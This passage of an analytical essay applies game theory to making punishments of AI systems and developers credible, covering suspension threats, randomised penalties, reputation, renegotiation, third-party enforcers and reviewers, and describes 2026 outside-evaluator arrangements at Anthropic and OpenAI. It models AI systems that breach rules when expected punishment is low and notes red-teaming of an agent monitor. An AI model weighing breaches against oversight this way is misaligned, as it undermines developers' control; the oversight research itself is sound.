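A stand-by that is a copy of the suspended system probably has the same fault, so the developer may not dare to switch to it. Developers also tend to find other work for idle capacity, and once the stand-by is busy, the developer's loss from a suspension goes back up to 8. The stand-by may also reduce the system's loss. If the system's goal is to get a task finished, and the stand-by will finish it, suspension hardly obstructs that goal. The threat stops deterring the system once its loss falls below about 4.4.

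When a regulator punishes a developer, the main drawback is often that the public loses a useful product. The regulator can reduce this loss in advance by requiring the developer to let customers move their data to a competitor, or to keep an older approved version available. Anthropic's 2023 promises to budget for a pause and keep existing models running had the same purpose, though such measures help much more with a short pause than with an indefinite one.

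### Making execution automatic

The developer can also have software suspend the system as soon as a monitor reports a breach. As with an automated reward rule, this achieves little if an engineer can lift the suspension soon afterward.

Programmers have met this problem with smart contracts, which are programs on a shared ledger that move money when set conditions are met. These contracts commonly include emergency stops and ways to replace the code, as Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026) point out in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, though many people think they can't be renegotiated. Some also impose a delay before an approved change takes effect, which a developer could copy. If any change to the suspension rule took 30 days, it would come too late to spare a system that had just breached, but also too late to correct a malfunctioning rule.

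The larger risk is false alarms. Suppose that deterring breaches saves the developer 1 per period on average, and that the monitor wrongly reports a compliant system with probability *q*. The developer loses 8 from each false alarm, which prevents nothing, so the automatic rule is worth having only if 8*q* is less than 1, or *q* is below 12.5 per cent. The rule would still deter the system as long as (0.9 − *q*) × 10 is more than 4, or *q* is below 50 per cent. The developer's losses therefore set the tighter limit. A stand-by that halves the loss from each false alarm raises that limit to 25 per cent.

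The developer could have an employee confirm each alarm. This removes false alarms and keeps most of the commitment, provided the employee checks only whether the breach happened. An employee who may also consider whether suspension is worth the trouble will usually decide against it.

### Threatening a chance of punishment

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, analysed threats of nuclear war in which the threatener does not fully control whether the threat is carried out. Nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a minor provocation, but a limited war might escalate whatever either side intended, and an adversary has to take that risk into account. If a threat carries a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and the adversary goes ahead anyway, both sides still have a nineteen-in-twenty chance of escaping it. Schelling added that a threatener who reduces the risk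 to himself also reduces it for the adversary.

The same idea helps with any punishment that is all or nothing. RAND's summary of *Randomization of Threats and Promises* describes randomisation as a way of making indivisible objects divisible. A one-in-two chance of suspension works like half a suspension. The system's expected loss from a breach is 0.9 × 0.5 × 10, or 4.5, which still exceeds its gain of 4. After a breach, the developer's expected loss from carrying out the threat is 1.5 instead of 3, so a pledge worth half as much is enough to make the developer keep its word.

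Randomising alone does not make a losing act attractive. A developer with no pledge would rather do nothing than take an even chance of losing 3. If the developer can still change its mind after the coin toss tells it to suspend, it again faces a loss of 3, and a pledge worth 1.5 is too small to make it go through with the suspension. The toss and the suspension therefore have to be a single automatic step. Schelling imagined a black box with a roulette wheel inside that would start a war with a known probability each day, and that its owner could not stop. He thought that the more automatic such a device was, the less reason an adversary would have to test whether the owner would back down.

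A lottery also leaves less room for monitoring errors. With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the net expected loss from a breach is 0.8 × 0.5 × 10, which is exactly 4, so the threat no longer deters. The chance of suspension would have to be above one in two.

Later systems may also misread the record. Schelling noted that surviving one round of Russian roulette is no reason to think the game safe. But a system that knows of three detected breaches, none of them punished, has to judge whether all three coin tosses came out against punishment, which happens one time in eight, or whether nobody tossed the coin. The developer should therefore use a source of randomness that others can check.

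A regulator rarely needs a lottery for fines, since it can set a smaller fine instead. It may need one for an indivisible punishment such as revoking a licence, and litigation often serves as that lottery because the regulator doesn't control the verdict. The regulator can therefore credibly threaten to sue a developer even if it would hesitate to revoke the licence itself.

### Relying on reputation

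A developer that oversees many systems in succession may suspend one to deter the rest. Let δ be its *discount factor*, the value it now places on a gain of 1 in the next period. If keeping the threat credible saves 1 in every later period, the total saving is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ). This is at least as large as the immediate loss of 3 if δ is at least 0.75.

That seems easy to satisfy when a period is a month, but the discount factor δ must also reflect the chance that there is a next period. If the developer has a 30 per cent chance of discontinuing the product each month, δ is at most 0.7. The calculation also assumes that every later system would learn of an unpunished breach and stop complying. If only half would, the saving at stake is 0.5 per period, and δ must be at least 0.86.

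A known end to the interaction is more damaging. In the *chain-store paradox*, which Selten published in 1978, a chain has branches in 20 towns and faces a possible competitor in each, one town after another. Fighting a competitor costs the chain more than sharing the market, but might frighten off later ones. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten off, so the chain shares. Everyone can foresee this, so a fight in the nineteenth town cannot deter the competitor in the twentieth, and the chain shares in the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten accepted the logic but said that if he had to play, he would fight early on and expect it to deter later competitors.

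By the same argument, if everyone knows that a developer will run exactly 20 systems, it will never suspend any of them, however much it cares about the future.

In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt can resolve the paradox. Suppose competitors think there is a small chance that the chain prefers fighting. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early, because sharing the market even once would reveal that it does not prefer fighting.

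We can apply this reasoning to 20 AI systems in turn, with no discounting and a developer that suspends when it is indifferent. A lax developer loses 3 by suspending and can recover that loss only if it has at least three later systems to deter. The last three systems therefore comply only if they put the chance that the developer is firm, and would suspend regardless, above 4 in 9. The threshold for each earlier group of three is 4/9 of the threshold for the group after it, so the first system complies even if it puts the chance that the developer is firm at only about 1 in 290.

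So a reputation for punishing can deter AI systems even when it is known when the interaction will end, but only if the systems reason this way and are unsure what kind of developer they face. A developer with a public record of leniency can't rely on that uncertainty, because the record may well be in the text that later systems are trained on.

### Punishing a failure to punish

In the reputation calculation, later systems punish a lenient developer by no longer complying. Game theorists call such a scheme, in which failing to punish is itself punished, a *penal code*. Dilip Abreu showed in the 1980s that these codes can be very simple. The designer finds the worst equilibrium for each player. If a player departs from the agreed play or from a punishment, everyone switches to that player's worst equilibrium from the next period on, whatever the departure was.

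Abreu's result applies to games in which the players move simultaneously in each period. In oversight, the enforcer responds after the breach, often within the same period. *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2015) shows that simple codes can fail in games with this timing when the players are impatient. In the following version of the paper's first example, an agent can commit two kinds of breach, only one of which the overseer can punish immediately. In the second period, the two parties work together, and the outcome is good, middling or bad for both.

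| First period | Agent, overseer | Second period, each | Total for agent, overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | 0, 11 | 6 | 6, 17 |
| First breach, overseer punishes | 1, 5 | 4 | 5, 9 |
| First breach, overseer lets it pass | 6, 6 | 2 | 8, 8 |
| Second breach | 3, 3 | 2 | 5, 5 |

The overseer punishes the first breach because doing so gives it 9 rather than 8, and the agent complies because complying gives it 6 rather than 5. Both choices hold only because the second-period payoff depends on which breach occurred. If both breaches led to a payoff of 4 in the second period, the agent would commit the second breach, which would give it 7. If both led to 2, the overseer would let the first breach pass, because punishing it would give the overseer 7 rather than 8.

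Punishment is hard to make credible when the overseer and the agent have the same later interests, because anything that rewards the overseer for punishing also rewards the agent. A developer and the AI system it depends on are in a similar position, as are a regulator and a developer that supplies most of its information. Their rules should specify what follows each kind of breach and each kind of response, and should treat an enforcer better if it gave something up to punish. Mailath and colleagues find a related problem when two enforcers must act together, because the larger reward has to go to whichever gave up more by punishing.

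### Forgiveness in repeated play

The code in the table has another flaw. After an unpunished breach, both parties are supposed to get only 2 in the second period, although 6 each is available. Both would prefer to ignore the breach and take the 6. If they expect to do so, letting the first breach pass gives each of them 12, so the agent commits the breach.

This is the renegotiation problem in a repeated game. Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed a widely used test for it in 1989. An equilibrium fails the test if it prescribes two continuations and everyone would be better off under one than the other, because the parties could agree to switch. The code in the table fails because 6 each is better for both parties than 4 or 2.

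A punishment can pass the test only if somebody, most naturally the punisher, prefers it to forgiveness. In the running example, suspension lowers the developer's payoff by 3 and the system's by 10, so both would rather go back to normal. To pass, the punishment would have to include something worth at least 3 to the developer. For instance, the suspension could be followed by a period of closely recorded work that gave the developer useful data. A fine that a regulator may keep passes more easily than an order to close a plant, because the regulator would lose money by forgiving the fine.

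The penalty for a lenient developer is fairly robust by this standard. Systems that have stopped complying gain from their breaches, so they have no reason to accept a fresh start unless they get something in return.

### What a contract can still achieve

Automatic execution does not prevent renegotiation if the parties can agree to switch the machine off. In *Implementation and Renegotiation*, Maskin and Moore (1999) study which rules a contract can implement when the parties can always agree to replace it. They assume that the parties can predict the new contract, that it is efficient, and that it leaves nobody worse off than the old one would have. If bargaining is slow or wasteful, some of the punishment survives, which makes the designer's task easier.

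Their main example concerns a buyer and a seller, and it carries over to a government department, the overseer, that orders an AI system from a developer. The system is worth 14 to the department if the developer does extra safety work, which costs the developer 3, and 10 otherwise. The system has no other buyer. Both parties will know whether the developer did the work, but a court will not.

An obvious contract sets the price just below 14 and lets the department refuse delivery and pay nothing, which is meant to punish a developer that skipped the work. But a refused system is wasted, so the parties will bargain after a refusal. If they split the gain equally, the price is 7 with the work and 5 without it. The department therefore refuses even a good system. The developer would earn only 2 more by doing work that costs 3, so it doesn't do it.

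Maskin and Moore prove that if the developer and the department are both risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain, no contract between them can let the developer recover more than half of the value it adds. When the developer claims to have done the work and the department denies it, a court can't tell which of them is lying, so the contract would have to punish both. It can't, because whatever one pays, the other receives, and they would renegotiate to avoid any penalty that wasted value.

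A third party that takes money out of the relationship solves the problem.

1. The developer states whether it did the work. If it says no, the department buys at 10.
2. If it says yes, the department can agree and pay 14, or challenge.
3. After a challenge, the department pays 8 to the third party and the contract ends without a sale. The department and the developer may then bargain as they like.

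| Department's gain or loss | Work done | Work skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to pay 14 | 0 | −4 |
| Challenges, then bargains | −1 | −3 |

The department challenges a claim only if it is false. A developer that lied then sells at 5, when it could have had 10 by admitting that it had not done the work. Doing the work earns it 14 minus a cost of 3, or 11, so it does the work. The earlier game between a buyer and a seller needed a ban on any later sale. This one does not, because the designer allowed for the bargaining when setting the payments. The third party does not need to know whether the developer did the work, but it must resist a side deal with the other two.

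If no third party is available and both sides dislike risk, a random payment between them can replace the 8. The uncertainty hurts both, and neither receives what the other loses. A machine has to make the draw at once, before the parties can agree to cancel it. The two economists say in a footnote that they disagree about whether this is practical. The method also depends on how much the parties dislike risk, and a large company may hardly mind a moderate gamble.

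With three or more informed parties, comparing their reports usually reveals a lone liar. The contract then doesn't have to punish everyone when reports contradict each other, and renegotiation restricts the designer much less.

A long punishment gives the parties several opportunities to bargain. If a regulator bars a product for two quarters, everyone may want to cancel the second quarter's ban once the first has passed. Watson (2005), in *Contract and Mechanism Design in Settings with Multi-Period Trade*, shows that the parties can counteract this if they can send messages to an outside enforcer before each step. Instead of fixing the second-quarter ban in advance, the contract can require new reports and set payments that give would-be liars the same total loss. The outcome is efficient, so the parties have nothing left to bargain over. This requires money that can pass between the parties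 and an enforcer with no interests of its own, so it fits a regulator and a developer much better than a developer and an AI system.

### Deterring an offer with a private coin toss

Courts generally refuse to enforce a promise never to renegotiate, so the parties cannot rely on one. As Justice Cardozo wrote in a 1919 judgment that Attar and colleagues cite, "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." The method of Attar and colleagues leaves the parties free to renegotiate but makes renegotiation too expensive to propose.

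The starting point is a 1990 model by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, in which a principal pays an agent for effort it cannot observe. Suppose a public authority pays a small developer 80 if a year passes without a safety incident and 5 if there is one. Careful work avoids an incident three times in four, and careless work one time in four. Each doubling of its pay is worth the same to the developer, and working carefully is as unwelcome to it as losing three quarters of its pay. These payments are just enough to make careful work worthwhile.

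Once the developer has done the work, the risk in its pay no longer serves a purpose. The authority expects to pay 61.25 on average, but the developer would be just as happy with a guaranteed 40. The authority will therefore offer a fixed sum slightly above 40, and the developer will accept. A developer that foresees this offer has no reason to be careful. In Fudenberg and Tirole's analysis, the principal can then get careful work only some of the time.

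Before accepting or rejecting such an offer, the developer can use the new contract's software to record privately that it has received one. The software then tosses a fair coin and shows the result only to the developer. Heads multiplies both payments by five, to 400 and 25, and tails divides them by five, to 16 and 1.

Suppose the authority has offered 40. After tails, the developer's old contract is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 8, so it accepts the offer. After heads, the contract is worth as much as a guaranteed 200, so it refuses, and the authority owes 306.25 on average. The offer costs the authority about 173 on average instead of 61.25. Even the lowest offer the developer would accept after tails, just over 8, would cost about 157, and an offer it would accept after either result would cost at least 200. The authority does best to make no offer, the developer never uses the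 coin, and careful work is worthwhile again.

The coin toss is an off-path punishment that the agent carries out because it is profitable. It works only if the authority cannot see the developer's message or the coin, because the authority would otherwise make its offer depend on them. A court must still be able to check the final payment, so the software reveals the message and the toss, but only if the original contract is carried out. Existing smart contracts cannot send private signals, so the practical version uses a public coin and lets the developer secretly choose which side raises its pay.

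*Mediated Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2025), an earlier version of the theory, relied on the legal doctrine of duress to secure time for the private exchange. The doctrine protects a party's ability to seek advice before it signs a changed contract. The 2026 paper relies on incentives instead. The developer wants to wait for an offer before sending its message, and the authority cannot remove its right to wait without the developer's consent.

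The basic design fails if the authority can add to the old contract without replacing it. For example, the authority could offer to take back 40 from a developer that receives exactly 80 and to pay 35 to one that receives exactly 5. Using the coin would change those payments and make the supplement worthless, so the developer doesn't use it and accepts a slightly more generous version of the offer. Attar and colleagues say that a modified contract prevents this by paying the same amount after every incident, whatever the message and the toss, but their paper omits the formal analysis. They also say that the method extends to offers made by the agent, which matters because a developer facing a penalty will often propose a settlement itself.

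The authority must be able and willing to pay 400 if the coin requires it. Otherwise, the threat against its own offer is not credible.

A developer could hardly use this method on its own AI system, because the developer can read what the system writes, change the software that tosses the coin, and change the terms without the system's consent.

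## Giving a third party the power to punish or to review

A developer that controls the software, the records and the rules can undo almost any device meant to bind it, but it has less control over decisions made by an outside body. Such a body may be willing to punish a breach that the overseer would rather forgive, or it may review the overseer's punishments and cancel the unjustified ones.

If a third party has the power to punish, it replaces the overseer as enforcer, and the follow-through condition depends on what the third party would gain and lose by punishing. A third party that can only review cannot make a threat credible if the overseer would not carry it out, but it changes how much the agent expects to lose by breaching and by complying.

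### An enforcer that does not bear the losses

In the running example, suspending the AI system prevents harm that the developer values at 5, but the developer loses 8, mostly in output. Suppose an outside body can order the suspension instead. It also values preventing the harm at 5 but loses only 1, in staff time. It therefore gains 4 by suspending the system and would do so even if it had not promised to. A breach would gain the system 4 but bring an expected loss of 9, so the system complies.

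Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, analysed a similar problem in income tax. A government audits tax returns to deter evasion. If the threat of audits works, the returns are honest and the audits find little, so a government that cares about its citizens' welfare will want to change its audit plans once the returns are in. It can commit to totals, but not to how the tax office divides its audit budget, because no outsider can verify that. Melumad and Mookherjee show that the government can do as well as if it were fully committed by delegating audit policy to a manager whose pay depends only on those totals, and that it cannot do as well by keeping the authority and committing to the same totals itself.

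The public information is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from who chooses the details. If the government divides the budget itself, it will do what it prefers at that moment. A manager will make the choice that pays best, and the government can design the pay scheme so that this is the choice it wanted beforehand.

A developer could give a safety team the authority to suspend AI systems and make the team's pay independent of product revenue. A regulator could assign inspections of developers to a separate office. The developer still has to keep its promise about pay, and the regulator still has to refrain from overruling the office. If the developer dismisses the head of the safety team after an expensive suspension, the next head will be more reluctant to suspend a system.

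Delegation without a suitable pay scheme may also be worse than a fixed policy. Di Porto uses Italian audit data to compare decentralised enforcement with a policy the authorities are committed to, and calculates the loss from decentralising.

An enforcer that bears few of the losses may also punish too readily. The outside body in the example would suspend the system whenever the benefit seemed greater than 1, even though the developer would lose 8. The developer would bear almost all the damage from a false alarm, which is a good reason to let someone else review the outside body's decisions.

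### Paying the enforcer to look away

In the example, the developer loses 3 if the outside body suspends its system, so it would pay up to 3 to prevent the suspension. The body gains 4 by suspending the system, so it would refuse any payment the developer was willing to make. But if the body valued the prevented harm at only 3, it would gain 2 from the suspension, and any payment between 2 and 3 would leave both better off. The body would then accept a payment not to suspend the system, and a system that foresaw this deal would breach.

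Side deals are a greater danger when a regulator punishes a developer. The AI system in the example loses 10 from suspension but has no money to offer. A developer that would lose 10 from a regulator's order can pay up to 10 to avoid it, and an enforcer that gains 4 by acting would accept much less. The payment could be a consulting contract or the prospect of a job rather than an obvious bribe.

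In *Contracting with Third Parties* (2009), Baliga and Sjöström argue that a third party can be useful even if it is corruptible, contrary to what some economists had concluded. In their example, an architect and a builder know how well each has worked, but no court does. Under the contract, both report on the work, and both pay a fine if their reports differ. The fines go to a third party, so nothing of value is destroyed and the two have no reason to renegotiate.

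The third party could secretly offer the builder a share of the fines in return for contradicting the architect. If each fine is 9, the third party collects 18. If it then passed 12 back to the builder, the builder would gain 3, the third party would gain 6, and the architect would lose 9.

This plan is weak because someone has to enforce it. Baliga and Sjöström assume that side deals are subject to the same limits as the main contract, so whoever enforces the side deal cannot see the parties' private reports and payments. Once the third party has the 18, it can deny that the builder sent the agreed report. Questioning them both does not help, because a past payment does not change what either of them wants now. The builder therefore can't rely on getting the 12 and does best to tell the truth.

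This defence works only if nothing visible depends on the reports. Their contract always sets the same public outcome, no trade, and leaves the parties to negotiate a better one.

A suspension, by contrast, is visible. The developer could promise the outside body 2.5 if the AI system is still running next week, and anyone enforcing the promise would only have to check whether it is running. Baliga and Sjöström's second model has the same problem. Two team members produce an output that everyone can see, but neither can observe the other's effort. Suppose they produce 20 if both work and 12 if only one does, and working costs each of them 6. The contract pays each member 10 if the output is 20, and otherwise gives everything to the third party. If both work, each gains 4. The third party can offer one of them 5 to stay idle, collect the 12, and keep 7. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a third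 party is useless here if the contract depends on output alone.

Their solution is to make it profitable for the third party to report a side deal with a team member. When output falls short, the third party may privately name one member as a colluder. That member pays a large fine, split equally between the third party and the other member. A third party that has made a side deal would therefore gain by reporting it, and a team member who foresees this will refuse the deal. A regulator could similarly reward an evaluator for confidentially reporting any improper offer from a developer.

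*Third-Party Budget Breakers and Side-Contracting in Team Production* reaches a less optimistic result: a third party does not help if a side deal can influence the private reports people make under the main contract. Whether a third party helps therefore depends on how much a side deal can control. An evaluator and a developer that expect to work together for years may not need a judge to enforce a side deal, since either can end the relationship if the other breaks the deal, so the less optimistic result seems closer to their situation. Publishing the evaluator's findings has advantages, but it also lets the developer check whether the evaluator kept its side of a deal.

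Another approach is to give the third party more to lose. *Restricted competition as a reward for public service. The case of auditors (1989)* suggests that a government should let tax auditors earn excess profits and threaten to revoke the licence of any auditor it catches helping taxpayers evade tax. In the paper's model, this keeps taxpayers honest with few audits. Suppose a licence earns an auditor 2 a year more than its next best work would, and the auditor's discount factor is 0.9. Keeping the licence beyond this year is worth 18 to the auditor. If the government discovers one corrupt deal in five, a corrupt deal has an expected loss of 3.6, so the auditor would refuse a bribe of 3 but might accept one of 4.

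As with the testing firms earlier, the threat to revoke an auditor's licence is not credible if the regulator cannot do without that auditor. For the threat to deter misconduct, the auditor's excess profit must also come from the licence. If the profit comes from a client that can take its business elsewhere, it gives the auditor a reason to please the client instead.

### Whether people punish on behalf of others

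So far the outside body has been willing to punish because we gave it a benefit of 5. Laboratory experiments show that some people will pay to punish a wrong done to somebody else. In the best-known study, *Third-party Punishment and Social Norms*, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2004) gave one participant 100 points to share with another who had none. A third participant, who had no stake in the division, could spend points to take three times as many from the first. Almost two thirds of these third parties punished unequal divisions, and the less the first participant shared, the more severely they punished. In a similar experiment on cooperation, up to about 60 per cent of third parties punished people who did not cooperate. But participants who had suffered the loss themselves punished much more strongly than onlookers.

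Joseph Henrich and colleagues later ran experiments on costly punishment in fifteen societies around the world. They found some willingness to punish in all of them, but the amount varied a lot.

In 2013, Eric Pedersen and colleagues reported that when an experiment avoided features that might have encouraged punishment, victims of unfair treatment punished it but witnesses did not. They suggested that participants in earlier studies had been asked in advance what they would do, and had mispredicted how they would feel. If so, those studies measured people's willingness to threaten punishment, and a threat is of little use if the person no longer wants to punish after the breach. Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested this in 2016 and found that asking in advance made no significant difference.

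The disagreement matters less for a professional enforcer, who is paid a salary and risks a career. A designer should probably work out what the enforcer gains from doing the job and treat any indignation as extra motivation.

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) model a regulator that can punish unsafe AI developers. A developer chooses whether to build a safe system, a regulator chooses whether to be strict, and users choose whether to adopt the system. Building a safe system lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, while a strict regulator lowers an unsafe developer's payoff by 1.5. Being strict lowers the regulator's own payoff by either 0.5 or 5, and punishing a developer lowers it by another 0.5, but the government rewards the regulator for each unsafe developer it catches.

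Suppose strictness reduces the regulator's payoff by 0.5 and users adopt the system regardless. If the developer is unsafe, the regulator gains from being strict as long as the reward is above 1. If the developer is safe, a strict regulator loses 0.5 and catches nobody, so it would rather be lenient. But a developer that expects leniency builds unsafe systems. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, with the regulator strict one time in three. The developer is unsafe one time in five when the reward is 3, and one time in eleven when it is 6. A larger reward reduces breaches but cannot eliminate them, because the regulator earns it only when there are breaches to find.

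Paying for inspections avoids this problem if someone can check that the inspections were genuine. A second version of the model also avoids it, because users adopt AI systems only when the regulator has a reputation for strictness. The regulator earns 4 from adoption, perhaps through a tax on sales, so its payoff is 3.5 if it is strict with a safe developer and zero if it is lenient. But if strictness reduces its payoff by 5, the gain from adoption is too small to make it strict.

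Buscemi and colleagues then had language models play all three parts. In single rounds with GPT-4o, making users' trust depend on the regulator's reputation increased trust and compliance. With Mistral Large, the same change led users to reject the systems, developers to build unsafe ones and regulators to be lenient. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while Mistral Large's recovered after an early decline in cooperation. Since the main result reverses with the choice of model, the simulations are weak evidence of how real regulators would behave, and the payoffs are more informative.

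### When a reviewer can overturn the punishment

To show the effect of review, we return to the version of the example in which the developer can withdraw some of the AI system's permissions. The system loses 5 from a withdrawal and gains 4 from a breach. The developer detects nine breaches in ten, so the expected loss is 4.5, which just exceeds the gain. Now suppose that a panel reviews each withdrawal and upholds only 70 per cent of the justified ones. The expected loss falls to 3.15, which is less than the gain, so the system breaches.

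The panel would have to uphold about 89 per cent of rightful punishments to preserve deterrence. Suspension is more severe and would still deter if the panel upheld only 45 per cent. An overseer that expects a lenient reviewer will therefore be tempted to threaten more severe punishments, which it is less likely to want to carry out.

Review can also strengthen deterrence if the overseer makes mistakes. Suppose the developer wrongly punishes a compliant system 20 per cent of the time. The system then loses an average of 1 to punishment if it complies, only 3.5 less than if it breaches and is punished at the usual rate. If a reviewer upholds 95 per cent of rightful punishments and 10 per cent of wrongful ones, the difference rises to about 4.2, which is enough to make the system comply.

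| Situation | Expected loss from a breach | Expected loss from complying | Difference | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes, no review | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | Yes |
| No mistakes, 70% of punishments upheld | 3.15 | 0 | 3.15 | No |
| Overseer punishes 20% of the innocent | 4.5 | 1 | 3.5 | No |
| Same overseer, accurate reviewer | 4.28 | 0.1 | 4.18 | Yes |
| Same, with a fee of 0.5 to appeal | 4.5 | 0.2 | 4.3 | Yes |

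Let *p* be the chance that the overseer punishes an agent that breaches, and *q* the chance that it punishes one that complies. The reviewer upholds a share *u* of the first kind of punishment and a share *w* of the second. The deterrence condition is then (*pu* − *qw*)*L* > *g*. Review improves deterrence if it lowers the chance of punishment more for a compliant agent than for one that breaches, which means *q*(1 − *w*) > *p*(1 − *u*). A reviewer that cancels the same share of both kinds of punishment weakens deterrence.

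The last row of the table relies on the agent knowing whether it is guilty. If review happens only on appeal and costs the agent 0.5, a guilty agent will not appeal, because a 5 per cent chance of avoiding a loss of 5 is worth only 0.25. An innocent agent will appeal, because its 90 per cent chance is worth 4.5. This suits a regulator overseeing a developer better than a developer overseeing an AI system, because the AI system may have nothing to pay with and may not know that it broke a rule.

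### The cost of a case and the cost of doing nothing

Review also affects whether the overseer punishes at all. Withdrawing permissions is worth 1 to the developer. If only 70 per cent of withdrawals are upheld, and a cancelled one has no benefit or cost, punishing is worth 0.7 before the cost of preparing the case. A developer that would have to spend more than 0.7 on records, hearings and staff time will not punish the breach. The same is true of a regulator that must go to court to enforce its orders against a developer. Even a reviewer that makes no mistakes can weaken a threat by requiring too much paperwork.

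Ordinary review also misses breaches that the overseer ignored, because there is no punishment to review. One remedy is to require the overseer to explain to the reviewer why it did not act. Suppose that the overseer is the developer, that 95 per cent of rightful punishments survive review, and that preparing a case reduces the developer's payoff by 1.2. Punishing then leaves the developer 0.25 worse off than doing nothing, so it will punish if writing and defending an explanation would reduce its payoff by more than 0.25. A duty to explain can therefore make a nearly credible threat credible. It is unlikely to be enough if suspension is the only punishment available, because explaining would then have to reduce the developer's payoff by more than 3.

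The duty to explain requires a record of detected breaches that the overseer cannot edit. The duty also gives the overseer a reason not to look hard for breaches, because it does not have to explain those it never detects. The reviewer should therefore check the monitoring as well as the explanations.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Most of the outside scrutiny that AI developers accepted in the autumn of 2026 gives third-party evaluators access to information and, in some cases, the right to publish what they find, but not the power to punish or to review.

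Anthropic has gone furthest in letting a third party review its work. In October it began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed material.

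Other evaluators have less freedom. Reuters describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of one chapter of a risk report. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. That may be a sensible way to build trust, but it also means that SecureBio is reviewing the company that will decide whether to give it more access.

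A third party's funding affects how easily a developer could make a side deal with it. METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies and is funded by donations and public grants, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

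Accenture, a consulting firm, will also evaluate Anthropic through its AI business, Faculty, but Anthropic is paying for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) notes that the two companies also run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They have a strong case. If a harsh report could put a joint business at risk, Accenture would have a reason to be lenient even if Anthropic offered it nothing.

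Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference for deterrence is that bank examiners work for an authority that can penalise the bank. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and can report incidents, but that Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models.

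### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which of its staff they speak to. It can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

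Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That conclusion seems right, judging by the published terms. Here a promise to accept oversight has the same problem as a promise to punish, since the company that made it also decided how to carry it out.

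OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* addresses some of the problems with side deals through provisions on disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether the company made major redactions. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as 5 October, both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought strict editorial control. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions.

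Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that characterisation. Whoever is right, employees who believe the two dismissed employees will tell assessors less.

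### What evaluators add without either power

Evaluators can still make punishments more credible by improving detection. In the running example, the milder punishment fails when the developer detects 75 per cent of breaches and works when it detects 90 per cent. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. If OpenAI repairs them, it should detect more breaches by its systems. Apollo's assessment has a similar purpose. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developer's intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect this.

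A few people can check only a limited amount. Mother Jones reports that the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents, which the team said had significantly worse judgment than human researchers.

An evaluator's main sanction against a developer is to publish a critical report, which may drive away the developer's customers or attract a regulator's attention. But the evaluator must be willing to publish, and it may lose access if it does. A nonprofit with its own funding has less to lose than a firm that sells the developer other services, so its threat to publish is more credible. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one in October and one in November, while it had staff inside the company. But Anthropic wanted the document reviewed, so this was a fairly easy test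 of whether METR would publish something damaging.

| Third party | Can it penalise the developer? | Can it stop an AI system? | Can it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No | No | Yes, with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | No | No | With Anthropic's approval |
| Assessors at OpenAI | No | No | Yes, with OpenAI's redactions |
| A state attorney general | By winning in court | Only through a court order | Yes |

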